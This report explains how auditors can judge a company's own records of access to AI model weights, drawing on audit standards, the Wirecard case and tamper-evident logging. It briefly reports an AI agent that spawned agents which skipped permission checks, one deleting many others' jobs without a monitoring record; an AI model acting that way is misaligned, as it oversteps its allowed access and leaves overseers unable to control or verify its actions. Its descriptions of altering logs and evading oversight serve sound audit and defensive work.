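# How Far a Company's Own Records Can Be Trusted in Audits of Access to AI Model Weights

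## How access to model weights is approved and recorded

Model weights are the numerical parameters that an AI model acquires in training. Any sufficiently powerful computer that loads them can run the model. They are stored as files, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls them "sequences of numbers" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. Some developers publish the files for anyone to download. In *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), RUSI, a British defence and security institute, calls a model closed when its weights stay private and outsiders can access it only through a controlled interface, such as a chat product.

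Developers of closed models also limit which of their employees may read or copy the weight files. They document these limits with request forms, approvals and logs, and an auditor checking the limits usually starts with these records. The records are self-supplied, meaning that the organisation under audit makes, stores or extracts them for the auditor. The conclusions an auditor can draw from each record depend on how the company produces it and who can change it.

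### Why one copy matters

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the concern that a thief could run the model on outside machines, where the company can't monitor it. The thief could then have the long, repeated exchanges with the model that Anthropic thinks someone trying to make a weapon would need. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so no file goes missing, and the developer can't turn off the copy.

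A company loses control of a model's weights as soon as someone makes an unauthorised copy, though any harm may come much later or never. Anthropic (2026) applies this reasoning in a June 2026 policy proposal, which counts the unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident" even if no harm follows. Some other events on its list qualify only once they have caused harm.

The size of model weights offers some protection against theft. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its weights take up several terabytes. It also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold them, though it called these limits preliminary when it announced them in May 2025. At one gigabit per second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer. At a hundredth of that speed, they take more than eighteen days, which gives security staff time to notice.

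Weight access means the ability to read, copy or change a model's weight files, which is different from the ability to send prompts to the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in an April 2026 incident a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send prompts. They used models outside their assigned work, and for roughly two weeks the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it, which ended their use of the model because they never had access to the weights. If they had copied the weight files, they could have kept running the model after the route was closed.

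The records also differ by type of access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and "detailed logging" among the protections for unreleased weights. For access to unreleased models through an interface, OpenAI commits to limiting the rate of use and regularly reviewing permissions, but says only that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged". An auditor may therefore have complete records of access to the weights but very few records of access through the interface.

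### One request, from form to expiry

Suppose an engineer needs the weight files for an afternoon to find out why a model gives different outputs on a new type of chip. The engineer opens a request in the company's access system and gives a reason. Under the procedure Anthropic described in May 2025, the engineer must also authenticate with a physical security key, a small device that a remote attacker with a stolen password does not have. A second person must then authorise the request at the time the engineer makes it. The resulting form or ticket is the approval record, which shows who asked, why, who agreed and how long the access was approved for.

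After a request is approved, the engineer can read the weights only after the identity system adds an entry, called a grant, that gives the engineer's account permission to read the storage. The identity system is the software that holds the company's accounts and their permissions. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a service of this kind, AccessManager, in which written policies determine who may approve access to each resource. Access to storage that contains weights needs more than one approver, and a grant expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

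When the engineer's account reads the files, the storage system records this in the access log, typically with the account, the file and the time. Anthropic reports that it collects security events in a central log and analyses them automatically. By February 2026 it also required privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour, so an afternoon's work with such an account would leave several sign-in entries in addition to the record of the files being read.

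When the grant expires at the end of the period, the account loses its permission. Expiry does not affect any copy the engineer made in the meantime. The last step is a periodic review, which runs on a longer cycle. A manager or a member of the security staff goes through the accounts that still have access and revokes it for those that no longer need it. The review produces a dated list of accounts and decisions.

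| Step | Record | Who makes it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and justification | Approval record | The engineer, in the ticket system | Ticket-system administrators |
| Second person's approval | Name and time on the approval record | The approver | Ticket-system administrators |
| Time-limited grant | Entry in the identity system | The identity system | Identity administrators, who can also create a grant that no one requested |
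| Hardware-key authentication | Sign-in log | The identity system | Log administrators |
| Reading of the files | Access log | The storage system | Storage and log administrators, who may be able to switch logging off |
| Expiry | Removal of the grant | The identity system | Identity administrators, who can extend the grant |
| Periodic review | List of permissions with decisions | A manager or security staff | The reviewer and whoever stores the list |

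The last column describes an ordinary corporate set-up. Anthropic's 2025 report does not name the people who hold these powers in its own systems, so an auditor would have to ask. The answer matters because one person may hold several of the powers. An administrator who can create a grant, use it and then edit the log could erase all record of an entire episode, whereas three separate teams holding those powers would have to collude to do so.

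A cloud provider that hosts the weights may keep its own access log. That log gives the auditor an independent source if the developer can't edit it or choose what goes into it. Anthropic requires audit logging and access approval from partners that host its models, but does not say in the 2025 report whether an auditor could obtain the partners' logs directly.

### What Anthropic planned and what it reported

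Anthropic argued for approval by a second person well before it described a working system. Its *Frontier Model Security*, published in July 2023, called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI systems.

A fuller plan followed on October 15, 2024, and is still on the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic planned to require authorisation by several parties and code review, so that no one would have standing high-level access to the weights. Employees would get temporary access with only the permissions the task needed, and only after a hardware prompt, a justification and another employee's approval. A central platform would store the main security logs, and staff would monitor weight access by hand and with automated alerts.

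Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding and said that "many" of the security measures were already in place, but it did not say which. So an auditor could not use the October text to show that any particular control existed on that date.

In its May 2025 report, published when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of protections, Anthropic described the two-party system as already running. The system required a security key, a justification and a second authorisation, and access timed out automatically. Anthropic also listed central logging, monitoring of access to weights and role-based permissions kept to the minimum. Its remaining tasks included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". So by the company's own account, some access still bypassed the standard procedure, though it did not give a number or refer specifically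 to access to weights.

Later descriptions have changed little, and each has redactions. The February 2026 risk report again lists approval by a second employee, with a footnote that Anthropic redacted on grounds of public safety. A later risk report, on Mythos Preview, repeats the item almost word for word, but Anthropic redacted the footnote to protect intellectual property. A security commentator's reading of the next company-wide report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds two-party approval still among ten listed controls. Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. There are sensible reasons to keep such details from attackers, but an outside reader may know the rule without knowing its exceptions.

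Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects model weights against "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request time-limited access. This exclusion therefore covers everyone entitled to fill in the request form. Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3; the earlier wording left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

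Anthropic claims only that the second approval makes an attacker who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. The approval may well deter a dishonest employee too. But an auditor who finds no fault with the procedure has learned much more about how it protects against stolen accounts than about whether it would stop a determined employee with a plausible reason to request access.

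### Three questions an auditor may ask

An auditor can judge whether the access procedure is well designed largely from documents and a demonstration. If the system lets engineers choose one of their own subordinates as approver, the design is weak even if everyone follows it faithfully. Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements. This is evidence about the early design, but it is little evidence of how the finished controls operated afterwards.

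Auditors test separately for operating effectiveness, meaning whether a control worked throughout a period. A sound procedure can lapse for a month when the ticket system fails or a deadline is close, so the auditor needs records from the whole period. Under the version of its policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic expected a "sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". By February 2026 it had moved away from fixed lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". An auditor now has to establish which version of the procedure applied on which dates before testing anything.

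Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put access controls and logging under what they call system-level audits. They value these audits for their realism, because the auditor tests the controls in live operation and can find out whether the logs capture the relevant events. They also expect the findings to stay current longer than those from tests of the models themselves, because access systems change less often than models do.

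The public would probably care most about whether anyone gained access outside the procedure. Approval forms are good evidence of operating effectiveness, but poor evidence of whether this happened. Suppose employees filed 40 requests in half a year, and the auditor finds a reason, a second person's approval and an end time on every form. If the forms are genuine, the approval step worked each time someone used it. Now suppose that in March a storage administrator copied the weights without filing a request, using an account that already had permission. The auditor would see the same 40 complete forms whether or not the administrator had made the copy, so the forms cannot help anyone tell whether it happened.

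An approval procedure that works smoothly makes honest staff less likely to bypass it for convenience, but it does not deter someone who wants no approver to know. To find the administrator's copy, the auditor would have to compare the access log with the approvals and look for a reading of the weights without a matching request. This comparison, called reconciliation, helps only if the log recorded the reading.

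The administrator is only one possible route to the weights. Anthropic's phrase "exceptions and bypasses" also covers emergency accounts and older systems not yet under the new procedure, if the company has any. The companies that host the weights are another possible route. A critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which on its face includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The argument rests on the wording of the policy, but it identifies people who would never appear on Anthropic's request forms. AI models are a newer case. Anthropic states that it occasionally gives Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", so an account in the log may belong to software acting on an employee's behalf.

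The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed that month. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The incident did not involve theft of weights, which would be harder to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place.

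Even for the events that a record does cover, it can fail the auditor in four ways:

- Someone may alter, delete or backdate an entry after the event, which is the failure that tamper-evident logs, built so that later changes can be detected, are meant to expose.
- An entry that no one has touched may be untrue, as when an engineer writes "debugging" on the form and intends to make a copy.
- The record may be incomplete, as it was at Anthropic for eleven months when one setting turned off both a misuse filter and the log of what the filter would have flagged.
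- The entries that the auditor sees may be unrepresentative, because the company chose them or because the list from which the auditor drew them left out the awkward cases.

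## When a company's own record counts as audit evidence

Financial auditors deal with the same four weaknesses, because most of what they examine comes from the company itself. Their profession has written rules for judging how reliable such evidence is. In the United States, the rules are in *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of public companies. Many other countries use ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). National boards reissue it under their own names, as in the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) in Britain and the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2022) in Australia.

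Both standards govern audits of financial statements, so neither binds someone reviewing an AI developer's access controls. They are still the best-developed guide to when a company's own record counts as evidence, since an approval form for weight access is much like an approval form for a payment.

The IAASB last considered ISA 500 as a whole in 2008 and added material on outside information in 2018. A replacement is open for comment until December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final version. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability, but for now auditors work from the existing text. The IAASB is only gathering information on audits of systems and controls, which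 are closer to weight access.

### How the standards grade evidence

Under either standard, an auditor needs evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, reading 400 approval forms instead of 40 would still not reveal a copy of the weights that an administrator made without filing a form.

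Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim being tested, and it often depends on which records the auditor starts from. The FRC gives the example of a company that may be understating what it owes. Checking the debts on its books won't reveal the ones left off, so the auditor has to start from unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments. Similarly, an auditor reconciling access logs with approvals has to start from the log entries, because access that nobody approved is missing from the approvals.

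The reliability of evidence depends on its source, its nature and the circumstances in which the auditor obtained it. The two standards give nearly the same general rules, but only ISA 500 compares written evidence with oral evidence.

| General rule | Stronger evidence about weight access | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable outside sources are more reliable than internal ones | A cloud provider's log that the provider sends to the auditor | The developer's own access log |
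| Internal records are more reliable when the controls over them work | A log that few people can edit, with a record of every edit | A spreadsheet that anyone on the security team can edit |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than indirect evidence | The auditor watches the system refuse a request that has only one approver | A manager says that the system refuses such requests |
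| Originals are more reliable than copies | The ticket, viewed in the ticket system | A screenshot of the ticket |
| Written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence | Notes from an access review, written on the day | The reviewer's memory of it months later |

These rules have exceptions. The FRC points out that an outside source is a poor one if it does not know the facts. For example, a cloud provider may know which account read a file but not who was using the account. The PCAOB adds that when a third party attaches restrictions or disclaimers to its evidence, the auditor should consider how much they reduce its reliability.

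The PCAOB's 2021 staff guidance, *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources*, mentions information that is more relevant but comes from a less reliable source. The developer's access log fits that description because it is the most direct record of who read the weights, but the organisation being audited controls it.

The standards treat the auditor's methods similarly. Asking staff, which auditors call inquiry, is the weakest method, and under AS 1105 it is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. Observation is better, but it covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and people may follow a procedure more carefully when they are watched. In reperformance, the auditor carries out the control independently. For weight access, the auditor could take the full list of accounts, decide from job roles who still needs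 access, and compare the result with the manager's decisions in the last periodic review. This would probably reveal whether the manager had approved every account without reading the list.

Both standards give inspecting records for evidence of authorisation as an example of a test of controls. An auditor who reads approval forms for weight access is doing this, so the method is conventional. The value of the evidence depends on where the forms came from and on the controls over producing them.

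### Checking a list that the company produced

Auditors call a record produced by the organisation they are auditing "information produced by the entity". The audit firm BDO's *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)* includes system reports, database extracts and manually typed spreadsheets in this category. Before relying on such information, an auditor working under AS 1105 has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The auditor also has to judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. ISA 500 has a similar requirement but gives the auditor more room to judge what each case needs.

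Suppose an auditor asks for every account that could read the weight files at any time from January to June, and an employee sends a spreadsheet with 212 rows. The auditor plans to check that each account had an approval. The FRC warns that when an auditor checks a set of items for authorisation, the results are less reliable if the set is incomplete. So the auditor has to check that the list is complete before checking the approvals.

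An auditor first needs to know where the access list came from. BDO distinguishes between reports that come directly from the system of record and reports that come from a data warehouse or pass through Excel, where someone can edit them. For weight access, the system of record is the one that determines whether an account can open the files, which may be the identity system, the storage system's permission settings, or a combination of the two. A spreadsheet that the security team keeps for its own use, however careful, shows only who the team believes has access.

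The next item is the query, the instruction that selected the rows. Suppose the employee asked the identity system for active accounts that belong to employees and have permission to read the weights. Removing these reasonable-sounding filters adds 48 accounts, for a total of 260. The added accounts are 31 service accounts, which software uses, 9 contractors' accounts, and 8 accounts that lost their permission in May. All 48 could have read the weights during the period. The employee may not have meant to hide anything and may just have reused a query from a headcount report. Even the list of 260 could be incomplete if some accounts get their permission through a group and the query checks only permissions given to individual accounts.

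The auditor then compares row counts. If the identity system reports 212 rows when the query runs and the spreadsheet has 209, three accounts are missing from the spreadsheet. The export may have failed partway through, or someone may have deleted them. Matching counts do not prove that the list is complete or unaltered. The filtered query gives 212 rows in both places, so the comparison cannot reveal the filters, and replacing one account with another leaves the total unchanged.

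The auditor can deal with some of this by watching the extraction. The auditor sits beside the administrator, reads the query, sees it run, notes the time and the row count, and takes the file before anyone opens it. The auditor should also read the definition of anything the query refers to, because a saved table called "all_accounts" may have its own filters. If the company refuses to show the query, the refusal has some value as evidence. The FRC makes the same point about managers who decline to give an auditor a written statement.

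Companies often delete electronic records after a set period, so under ISA 500 the auditor may need to ask the company to keep them or do the work while they still exist. If the identity system keeps 90 days of history, an auditor who arrives in July cannot extract February's permissions. A list of current permissions would also fail the requirement for precision, because it has no dates and the auditor is asking about a six-month period.

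#### Testing the data or testing the controls

BDO recommends testing the data by tracing items in both directions. The auditor picks accounts from the source system and looks for them on the list to test completeness, then picks accounts from the list and looks for them in the source system to test accuracy. In the example, the auditor might choose 26 of the 260 accounts at random from the storage permissions. On average about five of them would be missing from the spreadsheet, so the test would very probably reveal the filters. It would not reveal an account that an administrator had removed from the source system before the test, because both checks rely on that system.

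Testing the controls means finding out who can run the report, who can change its logic or the underlying data, whether changes need approval, and whether anyone investigates failed transfers. BDO notes that how much direct testing the auditor needs to do often depends on the strength of these controls. Relying on controls is efficient for a list of unpaid invoices, because the people who maintain the report rarely gain from changing it. But the administrators who maintain a report on weight access are among the people whose access is in question, so an auditor would have good reason to test the data as well, at least for administrators' accounts.

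When a test finds an account missing from the company's record, the auditor has to work out what else could be missing for the same reason. A single missing service account may be a clerical slip, or it may be the first found of 31 missing accounts.

### Outside information that passes through the company

A log from a cloud provider is outside evidence if the provider sends it to the auditor. Often, though, an employee of the audited company downloads the log and forwards it. The auditor then has a document that came from outside the company but was in the company's possession for a time.

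The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) acknowledged that US standards had not specified what an auditor should do about this, and added paragraph .10A to AS 1105. The paragraph applies to audits of financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, so for a company that uses the calendar year, it first applies to the audit of its 2026 financial year.

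Paragraph .10A covers information that a company received from an outside source and gives to the auditor in electronic form. The auditor has to understand the source and how the company received, stored and processed the information, including any changes the company made. The auditor then either tests the information for changes and evaluates their effect, or tests the company's controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

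The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) describes a case that closely resembles a log. A company gets a daily feed of customer payments from its bank, converts the feed into another format and stores it in its own accounting system. Because the company has processed the data, the auditor has to test the data, either by comparing a selection of payments with the bank statements or by testing the controls over the feed.

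A developer that imports a cloud provider's log into its central logging platform is in the same position. The platform may drop fields, merge repeated entries or discard event types that nobody thought useful. The auditor could compare a selection of entries from the platform with the provider's original log. In the staff example, the company also receives the bank statements through its own online banking portal, and comparing records with them works only because the auditor has already established, in separate work on the company's cash, that the statements are reliable. A provider's log that the auditor views through the developer's account would need the same separate check.

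#### The argument about cost

Audit firms supported the amendments' general aim but objected that the paragraph was too broad. PwC (2024) argued in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve the change, that auditors could read it as requiring tests of every item that came from outside the company, whatever the risk. Nearly everything a company gives its auditor is now electronic. PwC argued that in many cases the chance that anyone had altered the information was remote, so the tests would add significant cost without improving audits. It added that companies often scan paper documents and throw the originals away, which leaves the auditor with nothing to compare the scans against.

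The commission approved the amendments in August 2024 and encouraged the board to publish guidance. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, was still asking for clarification and said that either guidance or targeted amendments would be enough (CAQ, 2025). The board responded that September with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (PCAOB, 2025). Under the statement, the board will not treat skipping the separate testing as a breach if the auditor has concluded that there is "no more than a remote possibility" of a modification that would make the information unreliable. The auditor must base that conclusion on the assessed risk, the importance of the information to the audit, and the results of other audit work, including the auditor's study of how the company handled the information.

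PwC's argument is persuasive for evidence like the staff's low-risk example, thousands of small invoices from unrelated suppliers, stored as they arrived, because altering one would gain almost nothing. But PwC also observed that PDF files of bank statements and contracts are unlikely to be subject to the company's formal controls, which makes them easier to alter as well as harder to test. The same reasoning leads to a different answer for records of weight access. Deleting a single line could hide the only event that matters, and the person with a motive to delete it may be the one who downloads the file. An auditor who applied the board's three factors honestly could seldom call the possibility of alteration remote.

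### What makes a source independent

A source is independent if nobody in the audited organisation can decide which events it records, change or delete entries later, or choose which entries reach the auditor. A log on a cloud provider's servers is therefore not independent if the developer can switch off the recording of file reads, even if the provider's staff are honest and the developer cannot change or delete existing entries. The FRC similarly tells auditors to consider whether a company's relationship with an outside source lets it influence that source.

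The auditor also needs to know whether two sources are independent. Suppose a developer has an access log in its storage system and a second log on its security platform, and the same administrators run both. An administrator who copies the weights can delete the entry from both logs. Having two logs may help if one fails by accident, but they count as only one source when the auditor is checking what these administrators did.

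To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance, before the auditor looks at anything, that a company has a hidden violation of its access rules. Suppose also that its log would miss half of such violations and never raises a false alarm. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

Picture 1,000 such companies. A hundred have a violation and 900 do not. The logs reveal 50 of the violations, which leaves 950 companies with clean logs, and 50 of those have a violation that the log missed. The chance of a hidden violation behind a clean log is therefore 50 out of 950, or 5.3%. In general, if *p* is the chance beforehand and *m* is the share of violations that the log misses, the chance after a clean log is

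*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If each company also has a second log that misses half of all violations, for reasons unrelated to the original log's failures, that log reveals 25 of the remaining 50. That leaves 925 companies with two clean logs, of which 25, or 2.7%, have a violation. If the second log is merely a copy of the original, it misses the same 50 violations, so 50 of the 950 companies with clean logs still have a violation and the chance stays at 5.3%.

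Many pairs of logs fall in between. Suppose the extra log is a separate system run by the same administrators, and it misses 90% of the violations that the original missed, so it reveals 5 of the 50. The chance falls only to 45 out of 945, or 4.8%. An auditor who treated the two logs as independent would report a risk of 2.7%, a little over half the true figure.

The miss rate also depends on who might have broken the rules. A log may catch most engineers who exceed their permissions but almost no administrators who can delete their own entries. If the log would always miss a violation, *m* is 1 and the formula returns the original 10%, so a clean log is no evidence that the violation didn't happen.

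ISA 500 contains the same idea without the arithmetic. Consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered separately. If the sources disagree, both standards require the auditor to do further work to resolve the difference.

### Wirecard and direct confirmation

Wirecard was a German payments company that reported large sums of cash in trust accounts at Asian banks. On June 18, 2020, it announced that its auditor, EY, could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of this cash, about a quarter of the group's balance sheet. Wirecard said there were signs that EY had received false balance confirmations meant to deceive it. According to the documents, the money was at two Philippine banks, the Bank of the Philippine Islands and BDO Unibank (unrelated to the audit firm BDO). Both banks said Wirecard was not their client and the documents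 were false. On June 22, Wirecard said the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

The Financial Times reported that month that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked directly with OCBC, a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large amounts of cash. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY said in its defence that the fraud was elaborate and involved parties in several countries, and that even very thorough audit work may fail to uncover collusion. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies and banks.

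A bank is normally an independent source for its customer's balance, because the customer cannot decide what the bank's books contain. But the auditor had only papers that appeared to describe the bank's books, and people involved in the deception had determined their contents. So the definition of an independent source has to cover every step from the original record to the auditor. The trustee made those steps look safer than they were because it was, on paper, a separate party. A second document from the trustee, even on a different letterhead, would have been like the copied log in the calculation.

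Auditors address this problem with a procedure called confirmation. The PCAOB describes a confirmation response as a direct written communication to the auditor from the outside party. In practice, the auditor chooses whom to ask, finds the address without the company's help, sends the request and receives the reply. The company usually has to authorise the outside party to answer, but it does not handle the answer. Confirmation is especially useful because, under AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents, so a good forgery may survive inspection. To defeat a direct confirmation, however, a forger has to intercept the auditor's message or have help from someone at the outside party.

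An auditor of weight access could write to the company that hosts the weights and ask which accounts had permission to read them, whether anyone had switched off logging during the period, and whether the developer had other storage that it had not listed. The developer's own files are a poor source for the last question because they may omit the same storage. Financial auditors ask similar questions. The FRC notes that they use confirmations to check that something does not exist, such as a side agreement that would change how a company should record a sale.

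A direct reply can still mislead, because the person who answers may not know the facts or may be part of the scheme. Reuters reported that the Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the false Wirecard documents, so an auditor who had written to that employee could have received a worthless reply directly from the bank. An auditor therefore needs to reach an office with access to the provider's central records. Hosting companies also have a commercial interest in keeping a large customer, and their own staff may be able to access the weights. A provider's confirmation is good evidence of what the developer's accounts did, but it is another self-supplied record when it covers what the provider's own administrators did.

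## Whether a record has been altered or invented

An auditor who has traced a log or a form back to its source still needs to know whether anyone has changed it since. A record has integrity if nobody has altered, deleted or backdated it since it was created. It is accurate if events happened as it describes them. The request form with the false reason "debugging", mentioned earlier, has integrity but is not accurate. If an administrator corrects a mistyped account name on another form, that form becomes more accurate but loses its integrity.

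Someone who wants to falsify records of weight access has four main ways to do it:

| Method | Example | What may expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | An administrator replaces their own account name in the access log with a colleague's | An earlier copy of the entry, or its hash |
| Deletion | An administrator removes the line that shows a reading of the weight files | A gap in the entry numbers, or an earlier copy or hash of the log |
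| Backdating | A manager writes an approval in June and dates it March 4 | Proof that the approval was not in the log at the end of March |
| Invention | A manager fills in the results of an access review that never took place | Patterns in the records, or a comparison with other sources |

An earlier copy exposes an edit or a deletion because it contains the original entry, but an invented record may have no earlier version. If the manager makes up the access review on the day it is due, dates it correctly, and nobody changes the file afterwards, an integrity check will find nothing wrong.

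### Hashes and hash chains

The usual tool for checking integrity is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma in it gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

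An auditor who receives the hash of an approval form in March can ask for the form in July, compute its hash again and compare the two hashes. If they match, the form is the same to the last character. The auditor doesn't need to see the form in March, so a company can hand over hashes of confidential records without revealing the contents, as long as each record includes something an outsider couldn't guess.

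Separate hashes for each entry do not reveal deletions, because someone can remove an entry together with its hash. A hash chain solves this by computing each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash together. If *X*ᵢ is entry number *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the chain is

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ).

In a log of eight entries, changing the third entry changes the third hash, which changes the fourth, and so on up to the eighth. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry and their order.

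An administrator can still rewrite the log by deleting the third entry and recomputing the later hashes. The recomputation takes a computer almost no time, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. An auditor can detect the deletion only if someone kept one of the original later hashes where the administrator could not replace it.

Hash chains are also slow to check, because the auditor has to go through every entry between the one in question and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed a faster design that uses a tree of hashes. They calculated that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events would take about 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, whereas their tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

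### A tree with eight entries

This structure is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. The best-known logs of this type belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly recording the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) explains how such a log builds its tree and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

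For a log of eight entries, the log software hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains, the root:

```
                       root
                /               \
          H1-4                     H5-8
         /     \                  /     \
     H1-2       H3-4          H5-6       H7-8
     /  \       /  \          /  \       /  \
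    H1  H2     H3  H4        H5  H6     H7  H8
```

Suppose the third entry is the approval record for an engineer's request, and the auditor already holds the root. The company gives the auditor the approval record and three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash the approval record to get H3.
2. Join H3 and H4, and hash the pair to get H3-4.
3. Join H1-2 and H3-4, and hash the pair to get H1-4.
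4. Join H1-4 and H5-8, hash the pair, and compare the result with the root.

If the result matches, the approval was in the log in exactly this form when the company computed the root. If the company had altered the approval since then, it would need substitute hashes that still produced the same root, and finding them is infeasible. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other seven entries.

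Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. An inclusion proof for a log of about a million (2^20) entries therefore needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. The computing and storage required are therefore unlikely to be a good reason for a company to leave its weight-access log unprotected.

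Certificate Transparency adds a precaution that an auditor should look for in other designs. Before hashing, the software puts a zero byte in front of every entry and a byte with the value one in front of every pair of hashes. Otherwise someone could join H3 and H4 and pass the result off as a log entry, since its hash appears in the tree.

A tree can also help with the filtered query described earlier, which left 48 accounts off a list. In a variant that Crosby and Wallach describe, each entry can carry a mark, such as "reading of weight files", and each point higher in the tree shows whether anything below it has the mark. The hashes cover the marks too. When the auditor asks for every marked entry, the company can prove it has left none out by showing that each branch it omits has no mark. The company can also delete old entries under an agreed retention rule and prove it kept all the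 marked ones. These proofs depend on the storage system having marked the entries correctly.

### Showing that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log that has a particular root. If an administrator rewrites the log in May and computes a new root, every entry in the rewritten log will have a valid inclusion proof under that root. The auditor therefore also needs proof that the June log still contains everything in the March log, which Laurie and colleagues call a consistency proof.

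Suppose the auditor received a root on March 31, when the log had six entries, and another on June 30, when it had eight. The company supplies H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The auditor joins and hashes H1-4 and H5-6, which should give the March root. The auditor then joins and hashes H5-6 and H7-8 to get H5-8, and combines that with H1-4, which should give the June root. If both roots match, both logs begin with the same six entries. If someone had deleted the second entry in May, no set of hashes would produce both roots. The proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

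The position of an entry can reveal backdating. Suppose a log had 5,000 entries on March 31, and the auditor finds an approval dated March 4 at position 5,200. Someone must have added it after March 31, at least 27 days after its stated date. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a manager who approved the request by telephone and forgot to record it at the time.

### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

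These checks depend on the auditor having a reliable copy of the old root. If the March root exists only on the company's servers, an administrator who rewrites the log can also replace the root, and every proof will still pass. The company therefore has to send the latest root regularly to someone it does not control.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes methods to stop people from backdating digital files, even with the help of the timestamping service. In a follow-up, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explained that to show a document existed before a certain moment, someone has to use it to cause an event that other people can observe, such as the publication of its hash. The document must also contain information that nobody could have predicted earlier if someone wants to show that it was created after a certain moment.

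The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with Surety's then-current hash in the New York Times. To change an old record without detection, Surety would have to change printed newspapers that other people already have. *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* states that the security of Haber and Stornetta's scheme depends on the hash functions and on the "reliable availability of certain hash values". An auditor therefore needs to be able to find the published hash.

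An AI developer could send each day's root to its auditor and to a government body, or publish it. Entries made since the last root was shared have no outside protection. If the company shares a root once a month instead of every evening, an administrator who copies the weights on the 2nd has up to four weeks to alter the log, rather than less than a day. The auditor could also send the company a random number each morning to enter in the log. The company could then not have built that day's part of the tree before receiving the number, although someone might have drafted the entries.

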